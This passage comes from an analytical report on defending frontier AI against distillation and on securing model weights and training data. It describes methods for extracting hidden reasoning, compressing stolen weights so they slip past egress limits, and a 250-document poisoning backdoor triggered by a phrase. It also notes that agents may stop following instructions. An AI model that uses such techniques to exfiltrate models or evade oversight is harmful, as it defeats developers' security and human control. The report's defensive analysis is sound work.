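Anthropic tested how much the full reasoning adds to a summary of it, a narrower question that is closer to the laboratories' situation. A student model trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4 per cent on a coding benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Trained on summaries, it scored 71.8 per cent, so it failed about 44 per cent more often. OpenAI found a gap in the same direction on coding and defensive security tasks, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The gap remained after a light round of reinforcement learning.

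Both companies hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and these results support that decision. But a student model trained without the full reasoning still scored 71.8 per cent. How much of that score came from the summaries depends on the student's score before training, but summaries and finished answers are clearly of some use to a rival.

### Nine defences side by side

A useful defence has to make a model's answers less effective for training a student model without making them less useful to paying customers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured both effects for nine defences that alter answers before they leave the developer's servers.

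The first measure, which Jiang calls distillation effectiveness, is the student's test score with the defence divided by its score without it. A value of 1 means the defence gave no protection, and 0.5 means it halved the student's score. The second, distillation cost, is the fraction of the teacher's own score lost to the defence. If the teacher's answers score 80 before the defence alters them and 76 afterwards, the distillation cost is 1 minus 76/80, or 0.05. An ideal defence would bring the first number well below 1 and keep the second at zero.

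The experiment had four stages. First, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered 10,000 questions: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 on more open-ended tasks, such as creative writing and summaries. Jiang saved these answers so that every trial started from identical material. He then applied one defence to the whole set, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on the resulting answers, and tested the student on 500 competition mathematics problems, 164 short programming problems and 80 conversations, which another model marked from 1 to 10. He repeated the last three stages for each defence, and once with no defence, which gave 27 results to compare with the undefended student.

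| Defence | Versions | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording each answer | Three strengths | No consistent loss; the strongest rewording gave a slightly better mathematics score than no defence |
| Swapping some answers for plausible wrong ones | 5, 15 and 30 per cent of answers | Conversation score down from 8.20 to 7.63 at the highest rate; mathematics and code almost unchanged |
| Cutting answers short | 512 or 1,024 tokens | A few per cent at most on any test |
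| Removing the working | One | Mathematics score down from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent; no loss in code |

Only one of the 27 results showed much protection. Removing the working gave a distillation effectiveness of 0.463 in mathematics, and every other value lay between 0.93 and 1.03. Many of those small differences are probably due to chance. For example, the student trained with 30 per cent wrong answers did better at programming than the undefended one, but only by four problems out of 164.

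The failure of the wrong answers is the most surprising result, because this defence degrades the service so badly. A developer that used it on everyone would give three customers in ten a deliberately false reply, and the student would still learn to program as well as before. A developer could restrict the false replies to suspected distillers, but if it could identify them reliably, it could close their accounts instead.

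Removing the working had no effect on code because the program itself shows the steps, and deleting the comments around it takes little away. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that summaries made its student model worse at coding. Jiang's programming problems ask for a single function, and his student model already solved 91.5 per cent of them without the defence. Harder programming involves deciding what to change and working out why a first attempt failed, and the finished code may not show any of that.

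#### What the test leaves out

Jiang acknowledges the main limits. Both models were small and came from the same family, and the attacker was as simple as possible, asking each question once and training on the answers. He argues that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against a better one. That reasoning is sound for the defences that failed, but the one that worked might not survive an attacker who tried harder.

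Jiang also ran the teacher with its extended reasoning switched off, so the "working" he removed was the ordinary explanation in an answer. That is much shorter than the traces that Chinese laboratories are accused of collecting from Claude. The untrained student model also graded the conversations, so it may have scored answers in its own style more highly.

A more serious problem is that distillation effectiveness compares a student trained on a defended teacher with one trained on an undefended teacher, and not with the student before distillation. Alibaba had published a score of 75.5 per cent for the original student on a larger set of the same kind of mathematics problems, higher than the 67.8 per cent it scored after learning from the undefended teacher. The comparison is rough because the tests were not identical, but it suggests that the student learned little mathematics from this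 teacher, in which case the other defences had little to protect.

It also changes how to interpret the one success, in which the student fell to 31.4 per cent. Training on bare answers seems to have taught the student to skip working that it would otherwise have done, as well as failing to pass on the teacher's skill. A real rival would notice such a fall and keep its old model, so it would not end up half as capable as it began. The experiment is still good evidence that bare answers teach a student very little mathematics.

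### Which attacker a defence can stop

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more careful way to spoil a trace than rewording it or adding random errors. At most points in a sentence, a model has several acceptable next words. The method uses a stand-in student model to estimate which of these would most harm a student's training, and makes the teacher somewhat more likely to choose them. A customer should still get the right answer, but a student trained on thousands of such traces performs worse.

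The method also makes the teacher less accurate. In settings where the teacher still worked reasonably well, it reduced the student's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich. The teacher's loss would be hard to justify to a business that pays for the model by the token, even if rivals' students lose twice as much accuracy.

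Libon and colleagues focus more on whether the protection is real. They argue that a defence can be judged only against a specified attacker, which they describe by how many requests it can send, how many different questions it has to ask, and which API features it can use. They set no limit on what an attacker does on its own computers, because the developer can neither see it nor charge for it. Almost all the earlier tests, including Jiang's, had assumed the simplest attacker in all three respects.

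They then repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same teacher, student and 5,231 problems, changing only the assumed attacker. The defence looked effective against the simplest attacker, but the student's accuracy rose significantly when the attacker handled its data with the care any competent team would take. These small, realistic changes were enough to make the defence look ineffective, even though the team was not looking for the strongest possible attack. Allouah and colleagues also found that such defences performed much worse against a student that adapts to them than in the usual tests.

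Earlier machine-learning defences included tools to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style and filters to stop people from persuading chatbots to break their rules. Many of these did well against a fixed set of attacks, then failed against people who had studied the defence. Tests of distillation defences also tend to stop once the student model has finished learning from the teacher, whereas a real laboratory goes on training its model. A paper of September 2026 examined this later stage.

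Libon and colleagues warn that a defence with an exaggerated reputation could do more harm than no defence, because courts, regulators and investors might rely on it. This concern is fair when a regulator accepts a product's test score as proof of compliance, but less persuasive when a developer uses a cheap defence alongside several others. Even a measure that stops only careless copiers makes copying more expensive, and the developer can replace it when it fails.

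### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have relied most on withholding a model's reasoning, the measure that did best in Jiang's experiment. Customers who receive only a summary of Claude's reasoning still pay for every token of the full version, according to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Extended thinking*. OpenAI also shows customers only summaries, according to Libon and colleagues. They add that many developers have restricted access to the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word, which carry more information for a student model than the chosen word.

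There is some evidence that developers have tried poisoning too. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which contained a feature that added descriptions of fake tools to the instructions for some sessions. Anyone who trained a model on recordings of those sessions would presumably have taught it to expect those tools. This harms honest customers less than giving them wrong answers would, because they never need the fake tools.

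Claude's hidden reasoning is hard to keep hidden because Claude needs it again at each step of a long task, so the customer's program returns an encrypted copy with each request. Anthropic calls this copy a "thinking block". Moonshot and DeepSeek had turned these blocks back into text.

#### Preserved thinking

Anthropic responded with restrictions described in its support article *Preserved thinking*. When a developer sends back a block of Claude's reasoning, the API now checks that the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools Claude may use, and all the earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If they match, Claude continues from its old reasoning. If they don't, the API rejects the request, unless the developer has asked it to discard the block and have Claude answer without it.

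Suppose a company's program asks Claude to find a fault in some software. Claude reasons about it and asks for a test result. The program adds the result to the end of the conversation and leaves everything earlier unchanged, so Claude continues from where it stopped. If the program had also shortened the first message to save money, the check would fail.

The blocks from several of the newest models also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. This makes it harder for a distiller to move harvested conversations to a new account when Anthropic closes the old one. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes a similar limit between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read the blocks of the more advanced Fable 5.1. Anthropic has an extra reason for this limit, since less capable models have weaker safeguards against revealing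 what they read.

Anthropic introduced the main check gradually. For four models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation among new accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts. The check therefore covers more users of the newer models, which rivals would most like to copy.

#### What honest developers pay

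People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to do anything, but companies that build software on the API may have to rewrite some of their code. Many programs condense the early part of a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through, all of which alter what came before a thinking block. Anthropic concedes that such changes have legitimate uses and offers replacements for the common ones, some still in testing. Developers can instead discard the thinking blocks and keep their programs running, but Claude may then have to repeat some of its reasoning, and the customer pays for the extra tokens.

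If a program deletes a customer's personal data or a password from an old conversation, Anthropic's documentation tells the developer to also delete every thinking block after the point where the deleted text first appeared. Claude then has to do the rest of the task without that reasoning. The restrictions do benefit customers in one way, because an unchanged conversation is cheaper for the API to process again.

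O'Shei, a software developer, objects more broadly to hiding the reasoning at all. Customers pay for those tokens, he argues, and need to read them when a model works on its own for hours. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and a supervisor who sees it in time can stop the agent before it deletes something. O'Shei acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning is not always a reliable account of what it is doing. But he is right that hiding it has a drawback, since a summary written to be useless to a distiller may also leave out the occasional remark that would have alarmed a supervisor. Model developers can still monitor the full text, but customers then have to trust a company to watch its own product.

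### Spotting distillers and closing accounts

Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful to a distiller. Developers also try to limit how many answers a distiller can get by using classifiers, programs trained to tell suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic. In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect attempts to draw out reasoning and others to detect many accounts acting together. It said it had also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because people setting up false accounts had most often posed as one of these.

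Defending against distillation is difficult because distillers ask for things that honest customers also want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that every common method of collecting a model's reasoning can also have a harmless purpose. A teacher or an auditor, for example, may want to see each step of a solution.

Anthropic put its false-positive rate, the share of honest use that its defences wrongly treat as distillation, below 0.1 per cent. Because distillers are also rare, even a rate this low could mean flagging more honest customers than distillers. If 1,000 of a million accounts belonged to distillers, a classifier that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers. The 0.1 per cent is Anthropic's upper limit, and the other inputs are invented. More than half of the flagged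 accounts would be innocent, so Anthropic would need other evidence before closing them. A developer can accept such errors more easily when the penalty for being flagged is a shorter summary than when it is a ban.

Bans alone accomplish little, because resellers keep thousands of accounts in reserve. OpenAI has closed between several thousand and several tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation this year, according to *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written item on the Chinese technology site DoNews. If that is accurate, the number reflects how easily distillers open new accounts as much as how well OpenAI finds them. Still, a reseller that loses accounts has to buy new telephone numbers and payment cards, and some of its stored conversations become less useful under the new rules.

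### Anthropic's 90 to 99 per cent

On 12 October Anthropic said "early evidence" suggested the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the more exact claim that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is the same range.

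The more exact version covers only reasoning, and a distiller who gets none of Claude's full reasoning may still collect its answers, code and summaries. The range is also wide. If distillers had been taking a billion reasoning tokens a week, they would now be getting between 10 million and 100 million, and a laboratory might find 100 million well worth the effort.

Anthropic can count only the distillers it has found. If some moved to accounts that its classifiers did not recognise, its total would omit the reasoning they collected, and the defences would seem more effective than they were. FireEye's count of Chinese break-ins after 2014 had the same weakness. However, the restrictions on thinking blocks apply to every covered account, whether or not Anthropic suspects it. They should reduce extraction even by distillers it has never noticed, though nobody can measure by how much.

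The most important qualification, which Libon and colleagues also attach to the laboratory experiments, is Anthropic's admission that no highly sophisticated, persistent attempt had yet tested its defences. Distillers whose method has just stopped working need time to look for another, and the October figure covers only the first weeks after Anthropic's latest change. Anthropic did describe its results as "early evidence" when it could have made a bolder claim.

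### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI published its own results on 20 November, seven weeks after announcing that it had broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes several layers of protection: training models to resist distillation, safeguards on individual requests and replies, and investigations of coordinated accounts. The safeguards resemble Anthropic's. If a program edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it, and classifiers check the model's output, including what it sends to other programs, for traces of its reasoning, as O'Shei describes.

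OpenAI measured the effect by attacking its own models. Attempts to recover hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 per cent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures are averages (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026), so some kinds of attack may have succeeded more often than others. DoNews also reports that the success rate for recovering the reasoning behind a reply in progress fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, and that six models acted as attackers, but it is the only source for these details.

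At the starting point in September, more than half of the attempts in this test worked against OpenAI's best public model, even though the company had been hiding its models' reasoning from customers since 2024. So for about two years, customers could not read the reasoning, while a determined distiller may often have been able to recover it.

The fall to 0.2 per cent is too large for chance to explain, but its effect outside the test depends on how distillers behave. At that rate, a distiller who made a million attempts would succeed about 2,000 times, compared with 540,000 before. OpenAI would also have a million chances to notice the failures and close the accounts, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of defence. However, the company chose the attacks in the test and knew which ones had worked before. A distiller will spend little time on methods that now almost always fail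 and will look for one that was not tested.

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their defences on safety as well as commercial grounds. A rival can copy a model's skill at finding software flaws without copying the restrictions that stop the model from helping criminals. Anthropic cites Zhipu, which it says distilled American models' cybersecurity abilities. The same concern led OpenAI to use security work for its comparison of full traces and summaries. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply just as well to a lawfully developed Chinese model with the same abilities and equally weak safeguards.

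### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Jiang found that most defences barely affect what a student model learns, while Anthropic and OpenAI report reductions of 90 per cent or more. Both can be right because they measured different things. An experiment gives the student a full set of altered answers and tests what it has learned, whereas a company counts what leaves its platform and never sees the student. Jiang also deliberately excluded classifiers and limits on requests, which make up much of the companies' defences. Hiding the reasoning, the defence the companies rely on most, was the only one that did well in his test.

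Two further steps are needed to infer from the companies' figures that a rival has been weakened. The first is to estimate how much less a student learns from fewer traces. A 90 per cent cut in traces usually reduces learning by less than 90 per cent, because a student tends to learn more from its first thousand examples than from its hundredth thousand. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 started with only about 5,000 of its answers. Losing nine-tenths of its traces would not harm a laboratory that had been collecting ten times as many as it could use, but it would harm one that had just enough. Training the same student on steadily smaller sets of frontier traces would show where the harm begins.

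Even if Anthropic hid all of Claude's reasoning, a rival could still train on summaries of it. In Anthropic's test, training on summaries instead of the full reasoning lowered the student model's coding score by 8.6 percentage points. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one student on one benchmark, and the loss could be larger on long tasks, where the reasoning matters more. But a loss of 8.6 points seems more likely to delay a rival than to stop it. If models were improving by 20 points a year on that benchmark, the loss would set a rival back about five months.

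The deployed defences probably make distillation considerably more expensive and its results somewhat worse. That is useful, and most companies in the older disputes could not say as much of their precautions. But it is not good evidence that American developers can prevent a capable rival from learning from a product they sell to the public.

### Delays in China

The most direct evidence of whether the defences work would come from the Chinese laboratories' own models. In late November Reuters reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot, both of which American agencies had accused of distillation. The timing is consistent with the defences having contributed to the delays. Anthropic began restricting new accounts at the end of August, and a laboratory that needed fresh traces for the last stages of training would have run short within a couple of months.

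A shortage of chips is the obvious alternative explanation for the delay. Chinese laboratories had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November made many of those data centres apply for licences. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access completely. The rule took effect too late to have caused a delay that began earlier in the autumn, but data centres may have started turning Chinese customers away before they had to. Older export controls had also left the laboratories short of chips for years.

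The two causes should have different effects. A laboratory without enough chips would struggle to train a large model and might have to ration its service to customers. A laboratory without traces could still train the large model, but would have trouble with the later stages of training that make it good at coding and agentic work. If a delayed model turned out to be large and fluent but unusually weak at long tasks, that would be some evidence that the distillation defences had worked.

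The effects of chip shortages and distillation can't simply be added together, because a shortage could change how much distillation takes place. It could reduce distillation, as Anthropic has argued, or encourage it by making shortcuts more valuable to a laboratory that lacks the chips to run many experiments of its own.

People in the industry also have reasons to prefer one explanation. It is less embarrassing for a Chinese laboratory to blame American export controls than to admit that it needed Claude's reasoning, while an American developer would like to credit its own engineers. It would help to compare Z.AI and Moonshot with Chinese laboratories that had the same trouble getting chips but relied less on American models, if outsiders could identify them.

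## Expert assessments of security for model weights and training data

Stealing a model's weights gives a laboratory the model itself, while training on the model's answers produces only an imperfect copy. Companies and officials discussing how to prevent weight theft mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published to give developers and governments a shared vocabulary.

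### How RAND built its scale

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. From these interviews and published cases, they listed 38 ways to gain access to a company's model weights, in nine groups ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

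Before compiling this list, the researchers had defined five classes of attacker by the size of their operations. They then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, the chance that a single operation by each class would succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. Each security level is the protection needed to stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what it adds |
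|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login; prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights, kept on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
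| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Output limits built into hardware; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. It gave five years as an example of how long the necessary measures might take to develop and install, though people often quote that figure as RAND's estimate.

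The scores are informed opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and the researchers combined their answers into what they called a conceptual "center of mass". Nobody measured how many thefts the SL3 specification prevents in practice, so a developer can't use the scale to calculate how much moving from SL2 to SL3 would reduce its risk. To measure that, researchers would need data from many similar companies and a record of failed attempts, including those nobody noticed.

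It is also unclear whether the scores are too high or too low. RAND overruled experts who called a method infeasible when there were known cases of it, but no record could prove a method impossible, so these corrections would tend to push the scores up. The scores may still be too low, because officials told the researchers that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts agreed fairly closely about amateurs and criminals and much less about states, so the scores for the lower levels deserve more confidence than those for the upper ones.

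### Where the work stands in 2026

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has made the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into building plans. In March it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on things a developer must order years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which is close to RAND's five years, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

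The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The most valuable models run in still more isolated areas within it, called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building, shielded to stop radio signals from leaking out. Engineers may not write code interactively inside an enclave, and every program must pass testing and carry a digital signature before it runs there.

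A company could not sell public access to a model on such a network. Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more by using its best model internally than by renting it out. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast and the timetable for SL5 both hold, the model that most needs SL5 could be built before SL5 is ready.

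For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists what the field should do first. The top priority by importance was a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. Confidential computing, which protects weights while a model runs, came fourth, protocols for auditing companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The specialists evidently doubted that companies could solve the problem by engineering alone.

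Some of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI laboratories, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand its market. The field is also small. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both RAND's 2024 study and the agenda, and Vijay Bolina, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, advised on the RAND study, contributed to the SL5 draft and co-wrote the agenda. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

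### Protecting the weights

#### Fewer copies and fewer people

A thief can steal a model's weights from the worst-protected copy, which may be one that researchers left on a test server years ago. RAND's first practical advice is to find such copies and gather the weights in a small number of monitored places. This conflicts with the way developers sell their models. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the model runs in many data centres that Anthropic doesn't own.

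At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through a system that limits the output. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Everyone else would use the weights only through approved software, but poorly designed software could still let someone copy them. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a program can call it a trillion times and collect the whole model.

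Requiring two people to approve copying or changing sensitive code stops an employee acting alone, or a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. It fails if the second person approves the request without checking it. Linwei Ding got an intern at Google to swipe his badge for him, and a busy colleague might approve a routine-looking request just as casually.

#### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network, so larger model weights take longer to steal. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need a little over nine days to send one terabyte.

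Compressing the weights shortens the transfer. Developers normally compress a model only as far as they can while still running it efficiently, but a thief can accept a file that must be repaired before use. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold, then restored it with further training equal to about 0.01 per cent of the original amount. The restored model lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Compression of 16-fold would cut the nine-day transfer to about 14 hours.

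In their model of a theft, the defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day. A transfer lasting *T* days therefore succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *T*, which falls as the transfer takes longer. The table applies this formula to the one-terabyte example.

| Daily chance of detection | Uncompressed (9.3 days) | Compressed 16-fold (14 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 38 per cent succeed | 94 per cent succeed |
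| 50 per cent | 0.2 per cent succeed | 67 per cent succeed |

A security team that would almost certainly catch the slow theft would therefore probably miss the fast one. A limit of 10 megabits a second is useful only if somebody can detect the transfer and stop it within hours. A much lower limit would depend less on detection. At 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND suggests for a server that researchers use, even the compressed file would take almost 18 years to transfer.

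The 16-fold figure comes from a very small model. When the team compressed a 7-billion-parameter model about 11-fold and retrained it less, it scored 48.5 per cent on the general-knowledge test, while its maker had reported about 70 per cent for the original. The paper's higher estimate of 100-fold relies partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, and nobody restored any of those models to working order. But a state with plenty of chips could do far more retraining than these researchers did. RAND had told developers to treat their weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, and that margin now looks small.

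A low cap on outgoing data is also hard to maintain for a developer with a popular service. If the developer sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, 4 terabytes leave its servers legitimately. The stolen file in the example would make up less than 2 per cent of one day's traffic, and Brown and colleagues assume that the thief would hide it inside ordinary-looking answers to fake accounts. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, which some called extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Both could be right, because a public chatbot sends out far more data than a research server.

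Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden mark in the weights that would let the owner recognise a stolen copy. The mark takes few resources to add and is fairly hard to remove. It might help in court or in a sanctions case, but the thief would still have the model.

#### Encryption in use and hardware custody

Encrypting weights in storage or in transit does not protect them while the model is running, because the chip needs the unencrypted values to calculate. Confidential computing tries to protect them during use by keeping them in an isolated part of the hardware. Before the owner's system releases the decryption key, the chip must prove that it is genuine and running approved software, using a signature made with a secret built into it. Someone who controls the rest of the computer, such as a hacker or a dishonest cloud employee, should then see only encrypted data.

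RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the added delay at about 10 to 20 per cent and reports that most models still run without confidential computing. The paper also notes that the weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, where access controls keep other software out but a person with the right probes could read them. Jain, Go and Mahajan were promoting an alternative, which scatters the weights around the memory, so they had reason to stress this weakness. However, Thiergart and colleagues found much the same gap, and noted that chip makers exclude physical attacks from what their products are meant to withstand. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, extracting secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors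 with equipment costing less than $1,000.

A stronger protection would keep the weights inside sealed hardware. Banks already store their most important keys in devices that sign transactions without revealing the key, and RAND proposed a similar device that would return a model's answers without releasing its weights. Even an administrator with every password would be unable to copy them. No such device exists for frontier models, and a chip company has to design the protection into a chip years before it goes on sale.

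#### Vetting and outside attackers

Vetting aims to keep spies out and spot employees under pressure. Thiergart and colleagues would sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity, have staff fill in a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and check them again every 13 to 18 months. Only people at the highest level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. But a private employer can't search intelligence files, and the draft leaves open whether vetting without government help could be good enough for SL5.

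Repeated background checks are more useful than a single one at hiring. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files, so a check in 2019 would have found little.

Companies can also hire outside teams to attack them. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite external team with a large budget, access to designs and code, and permission to act as a dishonest employee. These tests are the closest thing to direct evidence in this field, because the team either reaches the weights or does not. A successful attack reveals a real vulnerability, but a failed one shows only that this team couldn't get in with the time and money it had. No contractor can imitate an agency with a billion dollars and a stock of undisclosed software flaws. Companies rarely publish the results, so the public learns little from them.

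### Secrets that fit in a conversation

RAND's first study left out training methods and data. RAND returned to methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which defines a parallel set of five levels and lists 44 ways such knowledge could escape. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the chips.

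Most protections for model weights do little to stop an engineer from revealing a training method in conversation. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human sources as a highly feasible route for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Leaks can be accidental, since researchers like to talk about their work at conferences.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the part of the secret that their job requires. It would have limited what Ding could copy from Google's internal website, but it also makes research harder, because researchers solve problems by learning what other teams have tried. The first two levels require little more than basic security practices, and the third adds formal labels for sensitive documents and a programme to watch for dishonest insiders. At the top two levels, companies would have to restrict researchers'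 travel and conversations and divide them among separate, shielded facilities, and many researchers would probably rather work elsewhere.

Tacit knowledge has been one of the better natural defences against hackers, but companies are making it easier to steal. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that businesses were writing down what their experienced staff knew so that AI agents could use it. Hackers could then copy some of that knowledge from the agents' instruction files.

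### Protecting training data

Much training text comes from the public web and needs no secrecy. The valuable part is what a developer has cleaned or commissioned, such as worked solutions by mathematicians and doctors. That material is small. A hundred thousand examples of 10 kilobytes each make a gigabyte, which would pass through the 10-megabit-per-second limit in about 13 minutes. Because the data is too small for a bandwidth limit to protect it as it protects weights, developers have to secure it in storage with encryption, separate permissions for each collection, and a record of who downloads what.

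Training data is harder to secure when contractors write and mark the examples, because they have to see the material and often work for several AI developers through the same agency. A developer can give each contractor a small share of the tasks and conceal which model the work is for, but it cannot stop contractors from remembering the kinds of questions it paid for, which may reveal what its next model will be good at.

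Besides stealing training data, an attacker can poison it by adding data in the hope that the model will learn a hidden fault. Lohn mentioned a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and British researchers in which 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number needed hardly rose with the size of the model, so a larger training set offered little protection. Gibberish is a mild fault, and nobody has shown that so few documents could make a frontier model leak secrets.

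American agencies and their British, Australian and New Zealand counterparts issued guidance on AI data security in May 2025. They advise developers to record where data came from and to use digital signatures and checksums to detect changes. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered. These checks can catch tampering after a developer accepts the data, but they can't detect that a file was poisoned before it arrived. The agencies also warn about web addresses in public collections, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the content there. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of two large image collections this way for $60.

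In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that outside data first enter a separate holding area, where automatic detectors would search it for hidden attacks and people would review whatever the detectors flagged. They concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The holding area is still worthwhile because a better detector could be installed there if researchers invent one.

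### What companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. These rules usually require stronger security for more capable models, but few use RAND's security levels consistently.

Anthropic says that under its original policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would either introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, or pause. In May 2025 it activated a standard called ASL-3 and announced more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and early limits on outbound data. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, but it did not cover top state programmes or employees who already had access to systems handling the weights.

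In 2026 Anthropic changed its approach. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that kept them alone might fall behind. SL4 security became a recommendation for the whole industry. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes one improvement, that Anthropic's own security must now cover insiders. The company's reasoning resembles that of the manufacturers who wouldn't complain alone about Chinese hackers. A developer that pays for better security bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its country and even to its competitors. The change is therefore understandable, but it leaves no developer obliged to act before the others.

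Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Security Level 2+" as the standard for models that criminals or terrorists could misuse. This level builds on RAND's SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In the September 2025 version, Google reserved Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

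| Company and framework | Stated security target | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3, now including insiders; SL4 recommended for the industry | Outside reviewers of its risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Level 2+" for misuse risks | Mostly Google itself |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its own "High" standard, with no RAND level | An internal safety group; independent security auditors |
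| xAI, August 2025 | Able to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Mostly xAI itself |
| Meta, February 2025 | For the riskiest models, whatever is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Mostly Meta itself |

Anthropic has the most developed arrangement for outside review. Anthropic says that since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Reading a report about security is still a weaker check than trying to break in.

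None of these companies claims it can keep out hackers working for the most capable states. Customers and legislators would struggle to compare the companies, because "High", "ASL-3" and "2+" are defined differently and no single inspector checks all three.

### What the law requires

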